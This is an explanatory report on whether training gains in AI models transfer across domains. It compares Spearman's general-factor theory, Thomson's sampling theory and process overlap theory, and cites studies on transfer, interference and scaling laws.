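# Whether capability gains transfer across domains in AI training: three theories of general intelligence compared

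## Correlated abilities and transfer between skills

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be quick at arithmetic and good at spotting patterns in abstract shapes, though nothing in the tests requires this. For more than a century, psychologists have argued about why. Developers of AI models now face a similar question about what else improves, and why, when they train a model to be better at mathematics.

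In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 5,000 mathematics problems. Its mathematics score rose from 40.6% to 66.3%. Its scores also rose in three domains it did not practice during this training: science from 10.7% to 19.6%, logic from 21.3% to 30.3%, and a set of puzzles from 2.1% to 5.9%. Improvement in one domain caused by training in another is called transfer.

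It is harder to tell what transferred. The science test, GPQA, offers four options per question, so blind guessing would score about 25%. The model scored below that even after training, most likely because it gave no usable answer to many of the questions. Some of the nine-point gain in science may therefore come from the model learning to finish its answers properly rather than from a better grasp of science.

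Training on one skill can also weaken others, an effect called interference. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a larger model on the same mathematics problems by different methods. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and another with supervised fine-tuning, here the imitation of worked solutions from a stronger model. The average mathematics score rose from 27.7% to 53.8% with reinforcement learning and to 49.8% with fine-tuning. On tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation or following instructions, the average rose from 45.7% to 53.2% with reinforcement learning but fell to 21.1% with fine-tuning. In this model at least, the effect of mathematics training on other skills depends on the training method.

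### The positive manifold

Suppose a thousand people take four tests, and their scores correlate as shown in the invented table below. A correlation of 1 means that the scores on two tests rise and fall together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that knowing one score doesn't help you guess the other.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Shape puzzles | Memory span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
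| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Shape puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Memory span | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Every entry in the invented table is positive. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and this report also uses the term for AI models whose scores on different tests all correlate positively. Real tables look similar. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports results from 217 adults in Ecuador who took 11 tests, and all 55 pairs of tests correlated positively.

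Factor analysis tests whether a few unseen quantities could reproduce such a table. Here one is enough. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the unseen quantity: 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for shape puzzles and 0.5 for memory span. The product of any two loadings is the matching entry in the table (for example, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for vocabulary and arithmetic). The square of a loading is the share of that test's variance, or spread in people's scores, that the unseen quantity accounts for. The four squares average 43.5%. The single dimension that captures most of the shared variation in a set of scores is the general factor, called g in people.

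The 43.5% is about what psychologists find in practice. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes psychologist John Carroll's re-analysis of more than 400 twentieth-century studies. All of them showed positive correlations, and in each a general component accounted for around 40% of the differences between people, sometimes more. This pattern is not limited to rich Western countries. *New cross-cultural analysis suggests that "general intelligence" is a human universal* (Fradera, 2018) reports an analysis by Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham of nearly 100 datasets from 31 non-Western cultures, where the leading factor explained almost half of the variance on average.

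The percentage depends on the method. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, the tests correlated at between 0.30 and 0.41. A principal component, which summarises all the variance in the scores, accounted for 55% of it, while a general factor fitted only to what the tests have in common accounted for 40%. Similarly, the first principal component of the invented table accounts for 57%. Anyone comparing such figures between people and AI models needs to know which method produced them.

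Even at 50%, half the variance comes from other sources. Some comes from abilities shared by similar tests, such as tests of memory or speed, some from skills specific to a single test, and some from luck on the day.

The positive correlations between test scores are a fact about people, not a product of the mathematics used to extract g. Stephen Jay Gould argued in *The Mismeasure of Man* that the mathematics would produce g whatever data went in. Deary and colleagues reject this outright, and they have the stronger case. If the four tests above did not correlate at all, no dimension could account for more than a quarter of the variance, which is one test's share. Deary and colleagues add that when a large group of people takes two quite different sets of tests, the two resulting general factors correlate highly. They still consider the cause of the positive correlations a mystery.

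### A summary or a cause

A general factor can be a cause of the scores or merely a summary of them, and the calculation is the same in both cases. van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, explain the difference with a thermometer and an economic index. If you take readings from several mediocre thermometers in a number of places, the readings will correlate across those places, and factor analysis will yield one factor. That factor is temperature, a real physical quantity that causes the readings. An economic index also condenses many correlated numbers into one, such as measures of how well different companies are doing, but it rises because the companies do well and has no effect on them.

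Psychologists call a factor reflective if it is a real attribute that causes test performance, as temperature causes a thermometer's reading, and formative if it is an index calculated from test scores. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, most statistical models of intelligence treat g as reflective.

The thermometers and the stock index would respond differently to outside intervention. Warming the room raises the reading on every thermometer, but holding a match to one leaves the others unchanged. Rescuing one company raises the index a little. The rescue may also help the company's suppliers because they trade with it, but the index plays no part in that. A high correlation between mathematics and science scores is compatible with any of these arrangements, but they differ greatly in how extra mathematics training would affect performance in science.

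Van der Maas and colleagues find both readings of g unsatisfactory. If g is a cause, it should be possible to identify it, but after a century of proposals, including mental power, brain size, working memory and processing speed, researchers still don't agree on what it is. Treating g as only an index leaves the correlations unexplained.

### How developers train and test language models

The stages of training are easiest to see in Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because its makers published nearly everything about it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a sequence that is typical in outline. The first three stages produce a base model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, here up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It then trains on a much smaller mix of 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen mathematics,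 code and general knowledge, and finally on long documents.

Post-training makes the base model more useful. For Olmo 3, it consisted of supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about 9, including repeated runs to find good settings. So when mathematics practice in post-training improves some other skill, the model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text about both.

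During training, developers save copies of the model called checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues released all of theirs. A researcher can test successive checkpoints and watch skills appear, roughly as one might test the same child every year. The tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Small models often score no better than chance on a hard benchmark, as Ettinger and colleagues note. A flat line early in training may therefore mean that the skill is absent, or only that the test is too coarse to detect it.

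### Three kinds of evidence

Evidence that two abilities are connected can come from comparing individuals, from tracking changes in one individual over time, or from an intervention. People often treat one of these kinds of evidence as if it were another, which causes most of the confusion about general intelligence in humans and machines.

The positive manifold is a pattern across individuals, in which people who are better than others at vocabulary are usually also better at arithmetic. Researchers have made the same kind of comparison for AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. These comparisons don't show what happens inside a single person or a single training run. Van der Maas and colleagues give the example of chess, where the amount of practice may explain much of why some people beat others, but a psychologist who knows this still knows almost nothing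 about how anyone plays.

Changes within a person can have a quite different structure from differences between people. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) had 101 young adults work through nine tasks on about 100 days over six months, which let them test whether a person who did better than usual on one task on a given day also did better on the others. They measured how evenly the nine tasks load on the leading dimension, with a maximum of 3. The measure was 2.93 across people and 2.08 within people, and the within-person figure fell to 1.06 once they removed slow trends such as improvement with practice. For almost all the tasks, the correlations across people predicted a person's daily performance no better than that person's own average did.

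The drop from 2.08 to 1.06 is relevant to AI training. The participants practised everything, and many of their scores rose together, which looked like a general factor. Schmiedek and colleagues wrote only about people, so applying this to AI is an extrapolation, though a small one. Pretraining raises scores on many benchmarks, and any two rising scores correlate, even if the skills are unrelated.

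An intervention, which deliberately changes one ability and measures the effect on another, can give a very different result from what their correlation suggests. Working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate several things in mind, is an example. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) reviews the relation between working memory and fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through new problems. Two pooled analyses that corrected for measurement error put the correlation across people at 0.72 and 0.85. Correlations this high make it seem that training working memory would improve reasoning.

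An early study seemed to confirm that training working memory improves reasoning, but its control group did no training. Better-controlled studies then found no such benefit. In one, 20 days of practice improved performance on the trained memory task by 44%, but the trainees gained no more than the control groups on a standard reasoning test. *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* pooled 87 publications and found no convincing benefit for reasoning, verbal ability, reading or arithmetic when the control group also received some treatment. Hagemann and colleagues summarise the results as gains of about 0.8 standard deviations on tasks close to the trained one, about 0.3 on other working memory tasks, and under 0.1 on the broader abilities.

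An experiment by Hagemann and colleagues shows that reasoning does depend on working memory. They gave 60 people a reasoning test together with a second task. When the second task occupied the part of working memory that directs attention, reasoning scores fell, and the manipulation accounted for 15% of the variance in them. Working memory training may have failed to improve reasoning because it mostly taught people the trained task and left the underlying capacity about where it was, as the modest 0.3 suggests. The training studies are therefore weak evidence against a causal role for working memory, but strong evidence against expecting practice to transfer just because two abilities correlate.

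Researchers who study transfer in AI have a large advantage over those who study it in children, because they can copy a single checkpoint, train the copies on different material and compare the results. Huan and colleagues did this with two methods of teaching mathematics.

### Three accounts of the positive manifold

Three competing theories explain why human abilities correlate. The latent-factor account holds that one underlying cause affects them all. The sampling account holds that different tests draw on some of the same small mental processes, and that this overlap produces the correlations. The mutualism account, which *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006) introduced, holds that abilities start out separate and come to correlate because growth in one helps others grow.

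Psychologists devised all three theories to explain differences between people, not the training of AI models. A theory could therefore be right about schoolchildren but wrong about a model such as Olmo 3, or the reverse.

A table of correlations will not settle the matter in either case. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that a mutualism model in which all abilities help each other equally implies exactly the same pattern of covariation among scores as a one-factor model in which all tests have equal loadings. No amount of adult test data could distinguish the two models. Van der Maas and colleagues also think it possible that all three mechanisms are at work in people at once.

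## The latent-factor account

The oldest of the three theories goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman. At a preparatory school, Spearman, in *General Intelligence* (1904), compared boys' ranks in four subjects with their musical ability and with how finely they could tell two tones apart. He obtained these correlations:

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
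| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All the correlations are positive, but their order caught Spearman's attention. Classics correlates most strongly with everything else, then French, then English, and with one exception the numbers never rise across a row or down a column. Musical ability even correlates more strongly with classics (0.63) than with pitch discrimination (0.40). Spearman concluded that all six depend, to different degrees, on one common function.

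### The one-factor model

In modern notation the theory is a single equation:

score on test *i* = λᵢg + sᵢ

Here g is a person's level of the common cause, which is the same for every test they take. The loading λᵢ (lambda) is how strongly test *i* depends on g. The specific part, sᵢ, is any skill that only test *i* requires, plus luck. Test scores and g are each scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the specific parts are assumed to be unrelated to g and to each other.

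On this scale, the correlation of two tests is the average, across people, of one score times the other. Multiplying them out gives four terms:

(λᵢg + sᵢ)(λⱼg + sⱼ) = λᵢλⱼg² + λᵢgsⱼ + λⱼgsᵢ + sᵢsⱼ

The last three terms average to zero, because each is a product of unrelated quantities. The average of g² is its variance, which is 1. That leaves λᵢλⱼ, so the correlation of two tests is the product of their loadings.

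Nobody can observe a loading directly, so Spearman needed a condition that he could check on the correlations alone. Take the invented table of four tests from the previous section. Vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.56, shape puzzles and memory span at 0.30, and the product of these is 0.168. Now pair the tests differently. Vocabulary and memory span correlate at 0.40, arithmetic and shape puzzles at 0.42, and the product is again 0.168. The products have to match, because each one multiplies the same four loadings (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5). Spearman (1927), in *The Abilities of Man*, called this the tetrad equation:

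r₁₂ × r₃₄ − r₁₄ × r₂₃ = 0

The two products can easily differ. If shape puzzles and memory span both depended on eyesight as well, their correlation might be 0.45 instead of 0.30, which would raise the first product to 0.252 while the second stayed at 0.168.

The schoolboys' table passes the test fairly well. For classics, French, English and music, the three possible products are 0.42, 0.44 and 0.42. The worst set is French, English, mathematics and pitch, whose products range from 0.30 to 0.42. The pitch figures come from only 22 boys, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

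Spearman held that when the equation holds throughout a table, every score can be split mathematically into a general and a specific part, but that this doesn't reveal what the general part is. He compared it to betting on a card that lies face down, where you have picked out one definite card without knowing which it is. He also conceded that g might turn out to be the product of many small elements, which wouldn't change his equations. The sampling account starts from that possibility.

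### Narrower abilities below g

The tetrad equation does not hold for tests that closely resemble each other. Spearman's clearest example was a pair of tests in which people crossed out every *a* on a printed page and then every *e*. Marks in Latin grammar and Latin translation also correlated too highly to fit the equation, partly because some children had been learning Latin for longer than others. He called such shared parts group factors and at first thought they were rare.

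Later researchers found many abilities narrower than g, and the theory became a hierarchy. Jensen (1998) illustrates it with 243 imaginary test questions in *The g Factor*, the fullest modern defence of the account. He groups the questions that correlate most strongly into 27 tests, the tests into nine narrow abilities, and those abilities into three broader ones, whose correlations yield g. According to Jensen, g has emerged at the second or third level in hundreds of hierarchical factor analyses. Carroll also arranged abilities in three layers with g at the top.

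The middle layer of Carroll's hierarchy may contain fewer broad abilities than he thought. *Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies* reanalyzed some of his data with newer methods and found that he had probably extracted too many broad abilities in most of the data sets. Almost none of the broad abilities provided much information beyond g. This weakens the case for the hierarchy but hardly affects the case for g.

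### The evidence for a single g

Spearman's own evidence was weak. His samples were tiny, and he relied on large corrections for measurement error. At a village school, one such correction produced a correlation of 1.01, which is impossible. His successors have much better data.

Jensen argues that test makers did not create the positive manifold by throwing out questions that don't correlate with the rest. He points out that psychologists have tried for a century to devise even a few mental tests that are truly uncorrelated, and have failed. Zero and negative correlations do occur between single questions, but they are small and become rarer as samples grow and cover a wider range of ability, as chance errors do.

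If g is a real quantity, different sets of tests should measure the same g, much as a mercury thermometer and an electronic one give the same temperature for a room. *Still just 1 g* (2008) tested this on 500 Dutch seamen, who took five test batteries that emphasized perception and dexterity and contained little language. The general factors from any two batteries correlated at 0.95 or more, except in pairs that included a battery of just four very similar pattern puzzles, where the lowest correlation was 0.77. An earlier study of three batteries had found complete agreement. *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests the Same?* (Floyd, 2013) also reports strong correlations, from five samples of 83 to 200 young people each.

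g does not depend on which tests a psychologist picks, provided they are varied enough. This does not show that g is a single cause, because any mechanism that spreads positive correlations fairly evenly over all abilities would give every broad battery of tests nearly the same general factor.

Defenders also point to what g predicts. Kaufman (2012) found an average correlation of 0.83 between the general factor in cognitive tests and the general factor in school achievement tests, using two data sets, one with 4,969 people. g also predicts success at work, and van der Maas and colleagues note that some researchers think its practical value is reason enough to use it. But g could predict these outcomes without causing them, just as an economic index can be an excellent predictor without causing anything.

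### The search for a cause

In his summary of the book for Psycoloquy's *Call for Book Reviewers* (1999), Jensen describes g as a property of the brain that causes the correlations between tests, not a skill or a mental process. He says it correlates with working memory, reaction time, brain size, the speed of nerve signals, and the brain's use of glucose. He leaves it to others to discover which physical features of the brain produce g.

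By 1927 Spearman had his own list of possible explanations for g, which included attention, willpower, blood supply and the glands. He favoured "mental energy", a common supply on which all mental work draws. In one experiment he cited, a person pulled repeatedly against a measuring device, and the pulls weakened whenever the person began doing sums. This suggests that two quite different activities compete for something within one person at one moment. But g also requires that people differ in the size of the supply and that those with more of it do better at everything, which the experiment doesn't show.

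Several causes can look like a single g only if they contribute in the same ratio to every test, or if one acts through another, as Spearman supposed the glands to act through the blood. If ability and zeal both affect test scores, and some tests depend more on zeal than others, the tetrad equation fails. Spearman illustrated this with a man who has income in both pounds and francs. He has in effect one sum of money if the exchange rate is the same everywhere, but two if it varies from shop to shop.

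The main objection to the account is that this search has failed. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that without an agreed cause, nobody can explain how g produces a test score, works in the brain or develops.

Defenders reply that a variable can be well established long before anyone knows its mechanism. Spearman wrote in 1904 that physicists measured electricity precisely without knowing what it was, and Jensen says much the same of gravity. Spearman also listed predictions of impossibility that proved wrong. For example, the physiologist Johannes Müller declared that nobody would ever measure the speed of a nerve impulse, but Hermann von Helmholtz measured it six years later.

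The reply works as a defence of measuring g and using it for prediction, but it is weaker when the aim is to change anything. Physicists who knew little about the nature of electricity could still generate it, switch it off and observe the effects, whereas intelligence researchers have no comparable way to manipulate g. *Time*'s Science column, in a report on Spearman's tests of some 1,200 people, described g as an inborn quality that "may not be increased".

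### What could play the part of g in a language model

Developers of language models can reduce a model's errors in predicting text by increasing its size, its training text and its compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training) in the right proportions. The errors shrink along a smooth curve, and such regularities are known as scaling laws. Spearman and Jensen wrote about people, so looking for their g in a language model is an extrapolation, but there are at least three candidates.

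Of the candidates for the general factor, compute is the easiest to measure and change. But it describes how a model was trained, and two models trained with equal compute can differ greatly if one had better text to learn from. Pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text, reflects such differences and is closer to what the model can do. But loss is itself a test score, averaged over a huge number of small predictions, so it may summarize a model's skills rather than cause them. The closest equivalent of Jensen's g would be a general learning ability inside the trained model that helps it learn any new task, but nobody has located this ability, just as nobody has located g.

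The relevant candidate for the common cause depends on the stage of training. Pretraining loss is fixed once pretraining ends, and later training usually adds little to total compute. If training on mathematics then improves performance in science, neither pretraining loss nor total compute can be the common cause that changed.

Spearman's point about pounds and francs applies here too, because scale includes both model size and the amount of training text. If factual recall depended more on size, say, and translation more on the amount of text, scale would act as two causes rather than one.

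### Scale and capabilities in one model

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, builds scale into the factor model itself. A plain scaling law predicts each benchmark score from a model's size, with nothing in between. A plain factor model infers hidden capabilities from the scores and ignores size, so what looks like a capability may merely be size in disguise. Kearns's "structured capabilities" model joins the two:

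capability = weight × log(size) + a remainder that size does not explain

score = loadings × capabilities + an error specific to the task

Scores also rise with capabilities along an S-shaped curve, which starts at the score that guessing would earn and levels off near 100%.

Kearns fitted this to the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 reasoning tasks. To test it, he left out one task at a time, estimated the capabilities from the other 18, related them to the lower 80% of scores on the missing task and then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 3.561 for a plain scaling law, which predicts from size alone. A more elaborate method, which replaces size with principal components of the benchmark scores, had an error of 1.473, but the difference between this and Kearns's result was not statistically significant.

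Compared with plain factor models, adding size improved two standard measures that weigh a model's fit against its complexity, but it made the fit itself slightly worse. In an ordinary factor model of these scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. In the structured model, the largest three accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, and Kearns concludes that the dominant general factor was an illusion created by scale. His own figures don't quite support this. The version with the S-shaped curve but without size gave 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve did far more than the size term to break up the dominant factor.

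Model size explains some of the positive manifold. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 once Kearns removed the effect of size. Some of the remaining correlation could come from scale, because he measured only the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and not how much text each model had trained on. He makes no causal claim, since he compared existing models without changing them.

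The three large factors also start to rise at different model sizes. One, which covers counting and simple parsing, rises in fairly small models. Another, strongest in tasks such as detecting sarcasm, rises in larger ones, and the third, which involves keeping track of several steps, appears mostly in the largest. This is still compatible with a common cause at the top of a hierarchy, but that cause would have to improve different skills at different model sizes, which Spearman's equation doesn't allow for.

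### What the account predicts for training

In Spearman's equation, training can change a score through g or through the specific part. If a change in training raises g by half a standard deviation (a measure of how far scores spread around their average), then with the loadings from the invented table, vocabulary rises by 0.40 standard deviations, arithmetic by 0.35, shape puzzles by 0.30 and memory span by 0.25. Practice that improves only the specific part of arithmetic raises only the arithmetic score. Applying this to AI training requires assuming that loadings estimated from differences between models also apply to changes within one model.

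The failure of working memory training in people looks much like what the latent-factor account predicts. Practice seems to have raised the task-specific part of performance a lot, the group factor for working memory somewhat, and g hardly at all.

Language models fit the account less well. The small model that Yang and colleagues trained on mathematics also improved in science, logic and puzzles. A defender of the account can answer that the training raised the common cause as well as the skill specific to mathematics. That answer is fair if the untrained skills rose in proportion to their loadings. But the loadings would have to come from other data, because someone who chooses them after seeing the gains can explain any pattern.

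The latent-factor account has a harder time explaining interference. When all loadings are positive, a change in g moves every skill in the same direction. Yet the copy that Huan and colleagues fine-tuned on worked solutions got better at mathematics and worse at tasks that need little reasoning. The loss must have come through group factors or specific parts, but the account doesn't explain why training in one domain would damage those of another.

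## The sampling account

Spearman's tetrad equation holds when a single common cause produces a table of correlations. In 1914 Godfrey Thomson, who taught education in Newcastle, worked out that a table can satisfy the equation without any such cause, and he used dice to demonstrate it.

### Thomson's dice

If you throw 20 dice and add up the spots, then leave five of them lying, throw 16 others, and add up the spots on those 21, the two totals will correlate over many repetitions because five dice count towards both. Thomson (1916) showed in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* that the correlation is the number of shared dice divided by the square root of the product of the numbers of dice in the two totals, here 5/√(20 × 21) = 0.244.

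Thomson then built ten imaginary tests out of 145 dice. 109 of the dice counted towards one test each, and the other 36 counted towards several, but never more than five. One throw of all 145 gave the marks of one imaginary boy, and Thomson and some students did this for a class of 36. On Spearman's own criterion, a value of 1 pointed to a general factor, and the marks from the dice gave 1.04, or 1.01 on a stricter version.

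The small class did not explain this result. Thomson also calculated the correlations that an unlimited number of throws would give, and compared them with those of ten tests that actually shared 19 dice. The two tables differed by 0.016 on average, and he estimated it would take more than a thousand boys to tell them apart.

Thomson concluded that Spearman's calculations could not establish that general ability exists, but he did not conclude that it is a fiction. He admitted in a note to the paper that he had arranged the overlaps by hand, so his counterexample shows that his explanation is possible but not that it is likely.

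His later work dealt with this by leaving the overlaps to chance. In *Correlation*, a review of the field from about 1920, Miner reports that Thomson by then called his view the Sampling Theory of Ability and thought chance would naturally produce Spearman's pattern. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike published his own version in 1927. *A conversation between Charles Spearman, Godfrey Thomson, and Edward L. Thorndike* (Deary, Lawn and Bartholomew, 2008) quotes Spearman's summary of Thorndike's view, which was that the mind consists of countless minute elements joined by "bonds". Thomson used "bond" for almost any small influence on performance, including genes, pieces of information and habits of thought.

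### Why random overlap looks like g

Suppose the mind has N small parts, and how good each part is varies from person to person, independently of the other parts. Each test uses some of the parts, and a person's score is the sum of how good those parts are. Test *i* includes any given part with probability pᵢ, so it uses about pᵢN of them.

If every part varies equally between people, the variance of a score is proportional to the number of parts in it. The covariance of two scores (the amount by which they vary together) is proportional to the number of parts they share. A part belongs to both tests with probability pᵢpⱼ, so the expected overlap is pᵢpⱼN. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

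pᵢpⱼN / √(pᵢN × pⱼN) = √(pᵢpⱼ)

If there are 100 parts, a test that uses 40 of them and a test that uses 60 should share 24. Their correlation is 24/√(40 × 60), or about 0.49.

Since √(pᵢpⱼ) is √pᵢ times √pⱼ, the correlation is again a product of two numbers, one for each test. This is the one-factor pattern, with √pᵢ in place of the loading, so the tetrad equation holds as well. One factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 perfectly reproduced the invented table of four tests. Sampling would produce the same table if vocabulary used 64 parts out of 100, arithmetic 49, shape puzzles 36 and memory span 25.

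These are expected values, and actual draws will differ from them a little. The tests with 40 and 60 parts will usually share between 19 and 29, giving a correlation between 0.39 and 0.59. If the mind has 10,000 parts and the tests use 4,000 and 6,000, the range shrinks to between 0.48 and 0.50. So as the number of parts grows, the correlations look more like those a single cause would produce.

In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) argues that chance alone does not produce the pattern, because Thomson had to assume parts that can help with any test, and such parts are general intelligence divided into pieces. On this view, the probabilities pᵢ are g loadings.

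This is correct as a point about statistics, and it refutes Thomson's stronger claims for "the laws of probability alone". But the two theories still predict different effects from an intervention. If g is one thing, whatever improves it improves scores on every test. If g is ten thousand independent things, an intervention might improve fifty of them and leave scores unchanged on the tests that use none of the fifty.

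Later supporters accepted that the correlations cannot decide between Thomson's model and Spearman's. In *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived Thomson's theory in a form where a person's mental capacity depends on how many bonds they have. In *Measuring mental capacity*, Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013) then showed how to fit this model to test scores. They call it statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, though it implies a very different picture of the brain.

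*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests that the geometry of the scores, rather than their correlations, might distinguish the models. With one factor and no luck, everyone's scores on four tests would fall along a single line, whereas a large pool of parts would scatter them in all directions. But Spearman's model also allows each test to draw on its own specific skill, which would scatter the scores too.

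### Process overlap theory

Thomson never said what the parts were. His theory also didn't explain the middle layer of the hierarchy, where verbal tests correlate especially well with each other, as do spatial tests. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway tried to fix both problems in 2016 with process overlap theory.

In their theory the parts are mental processes of two kinds. Some are specific to one domain, such as verbal or spatial processing. Others are executive processes, which direct attention in all kinds of tasks, for example by keeping a goal in mind or suppressing a habitual response. Tests in the same domain share both kinds, while tests in different domains share only executive processes. No single process is necessary for every test question, so there is still no general ability.

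The theory also changes how the parts combine. In Thomson's model they add up, and strength in one makes up for weakness in any other. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, which Conway and Kovacs wrote with colleagues, instead multiplies two probabilities:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(G − b₁)) × 1/(1 + e^−(S − b₂))

G is a person's standardised total on the executive processes that the question uses, and S is the same total for the domain-specific processes. The question's executive difficulty is b₁, and its domain-specific difficulty is b₂. Processes of the same kind still add up, so a strong spatial process can make up for a weak one, but a person must meet both the executive and the domain-specific demands to answer correctly.

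If a person's G and S exactly match the difficulty of a verbal question, each probability is 0.5 and the chance of a correct answer is 0.25. If years of reading then raise S by three points, the verbal probability rises to 0.95, but the chance of a correct answer rises only to 0.48 and can't pass 0.5 unless executive processes improve. Questions in every domain use executive processes, so weakness there holds a person back nearly everywhere, which is what Kovacs and Conway mean by a bottleneck.

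Conway and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each with 200 unrelated processes: 50 executive, 50 verbal, 50 spatial and 50 reasoning. A verbal or spatial question used about six executive processes and 14 from its own domain, while a reasoning question used 14 executive processes and six reasoning processes. The scores fitted a hierarchy with g at the top, and reasoning had the strongest loading on g, as it tends to in real data. Three simulated tests of executive processes each explained about 16% of the variance in g.

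Data from real people supported the theory less well. When Conway and colleagues reanalysed three earlier datasets, only one kind of executive test explained any variance in g that the others did not. They attribute this mostly to the earlier studies' methods. They may be right, since attention tasks are notoriously unreliable measures of individuals, but for now the simulation shows only that the theory's proposed mechanism could produce g.

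### Jensen's and Eysenck's objections

The standard objections to sampling come from Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck, and *A dynamical model of general intelligence* lists three. One is that some very narrow tests have high g loadings. If a test's loading reflects how many parts it uses, a narrow test should have a low loading.

A defender can reply that a task that looks simple may still use a lot of the mind. According to process overlap theory, a test with narrow content could also load highly on g if it relies on executive processes. But Thomson could count a test's parts only by its correlations, and Tredoux complains that he never defined a test's complexity separately. Until someone does, the same reply can be used to defend the theory against any narrow test that loads highly on g.

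Jensen and Eysenck also pointed out that tasks that appear almost identical can correlate less than tasks that appear unrelated. Repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, while scanning a display for a target correlates strongly with scanning one's memory for an item.

The sampling account explains this well, because it does not require tasks that look alike to overlap more than tasks that look different. Both scanning tasks involve comparing a target with a series of items. Repeating digits in either direction involves holding them in mind, but repeating them backwards also involves rearranging them.

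Brain damage is the hardest of the three cases for the sampling account to explain, because it sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest. If every test uses a random 40% of the parts, losing any sizeable group of parts should lower every score a bit.

This counts heavily against purely random sampling, but not against all overlap. In Thomson's original dice arrangement, no die counted towards more than five tests, so removing one would leave at least half of the tests unaffected. In process overlap theory, damage to verbal processes would harm only verbal tests, while damage to executive processes would harm almost all tests. However, this explanation depends on how the parts are structured, and no longer on chance.

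Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the findings behind the three objections are robust. They also think tests almost inevitably share processes, because nobody has managed to build a test that measures only one thing.

### Quanta and skill graphs

Two 2023 theories of language models also break ability into many small parts. Neither was developed to explain g, so comparing them with Thomson's theory is an extrapolation.

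In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that a network learns in discrete pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a small procedure, such as continuing a numbered list. The network either has it or doesn't. Some quanta help with far more predictions than others, and the network learns the most useful ones first.

The theory's main attraction is that it explains how abrupt learning can produce a smooth scaling law. Suppose the *k*-th most useful quantum matters in a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(1+α), where α is a positive number. Once a network has learned the first *n* quanta, its remaining avoidable error comes from the later ones, whose shares add up to an amount roughly proportional to 1/n^α. With α = 1, learning ten times as many quanta cuts that error to about a tenth. The network learns each quantum abruptly,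 but its average error falls smoothly because it is spread over thousands of quanta. Michaud and colleagues confirmed this in small networks that learned many artificial tasks at once, each needed with a different frequency.

Quanta, like Thomson's bonds, are small, numerous and common to many tasks, but the theory also gives an order in which models learn them. If every model learns the same quanta in the same order, models differ only in how far along they are. That distance is a single number, and as it increases, every benchmark score rises or stays flat. So under a strict version of the theory, tasks sample from many quanta within each model, but scores across models show something very like a general factor. Models trained on different mixtures of text should learn quanta in different orders, which would weaken this pattern. Tests of successive checkpoints can show how fixed the order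 is.

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) describes a graph that links each piece of text to the skills needed to understand it. The theory assumes that some unknown process picks a few skills at random and produces a text that requires all of them.

To measure understanding, Arora and Goyal imagine multiple-choice questions added to each text. One of their examples is a sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. To tell who feared violence, a reader needs to know something about demonstrations and councilmen as well as grammar. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on questions about texts that require it, and its competence at a combination of skills is its success rate on questions about texts that require all of them.

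Arora and Goyal then assume that scaling laws hold. Under these laws, making both the model and its training text ten times larger roughly halves the avoidable part of the model's prediction error. They also assume that wrong answers fall in the same proportion. Because the lines in the graph are random, the improvement spreads over the skills. Their main result is that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. This matters because 10,000 skills make more than 400 trillion sets of four, too many for most of them to have appeared in training.

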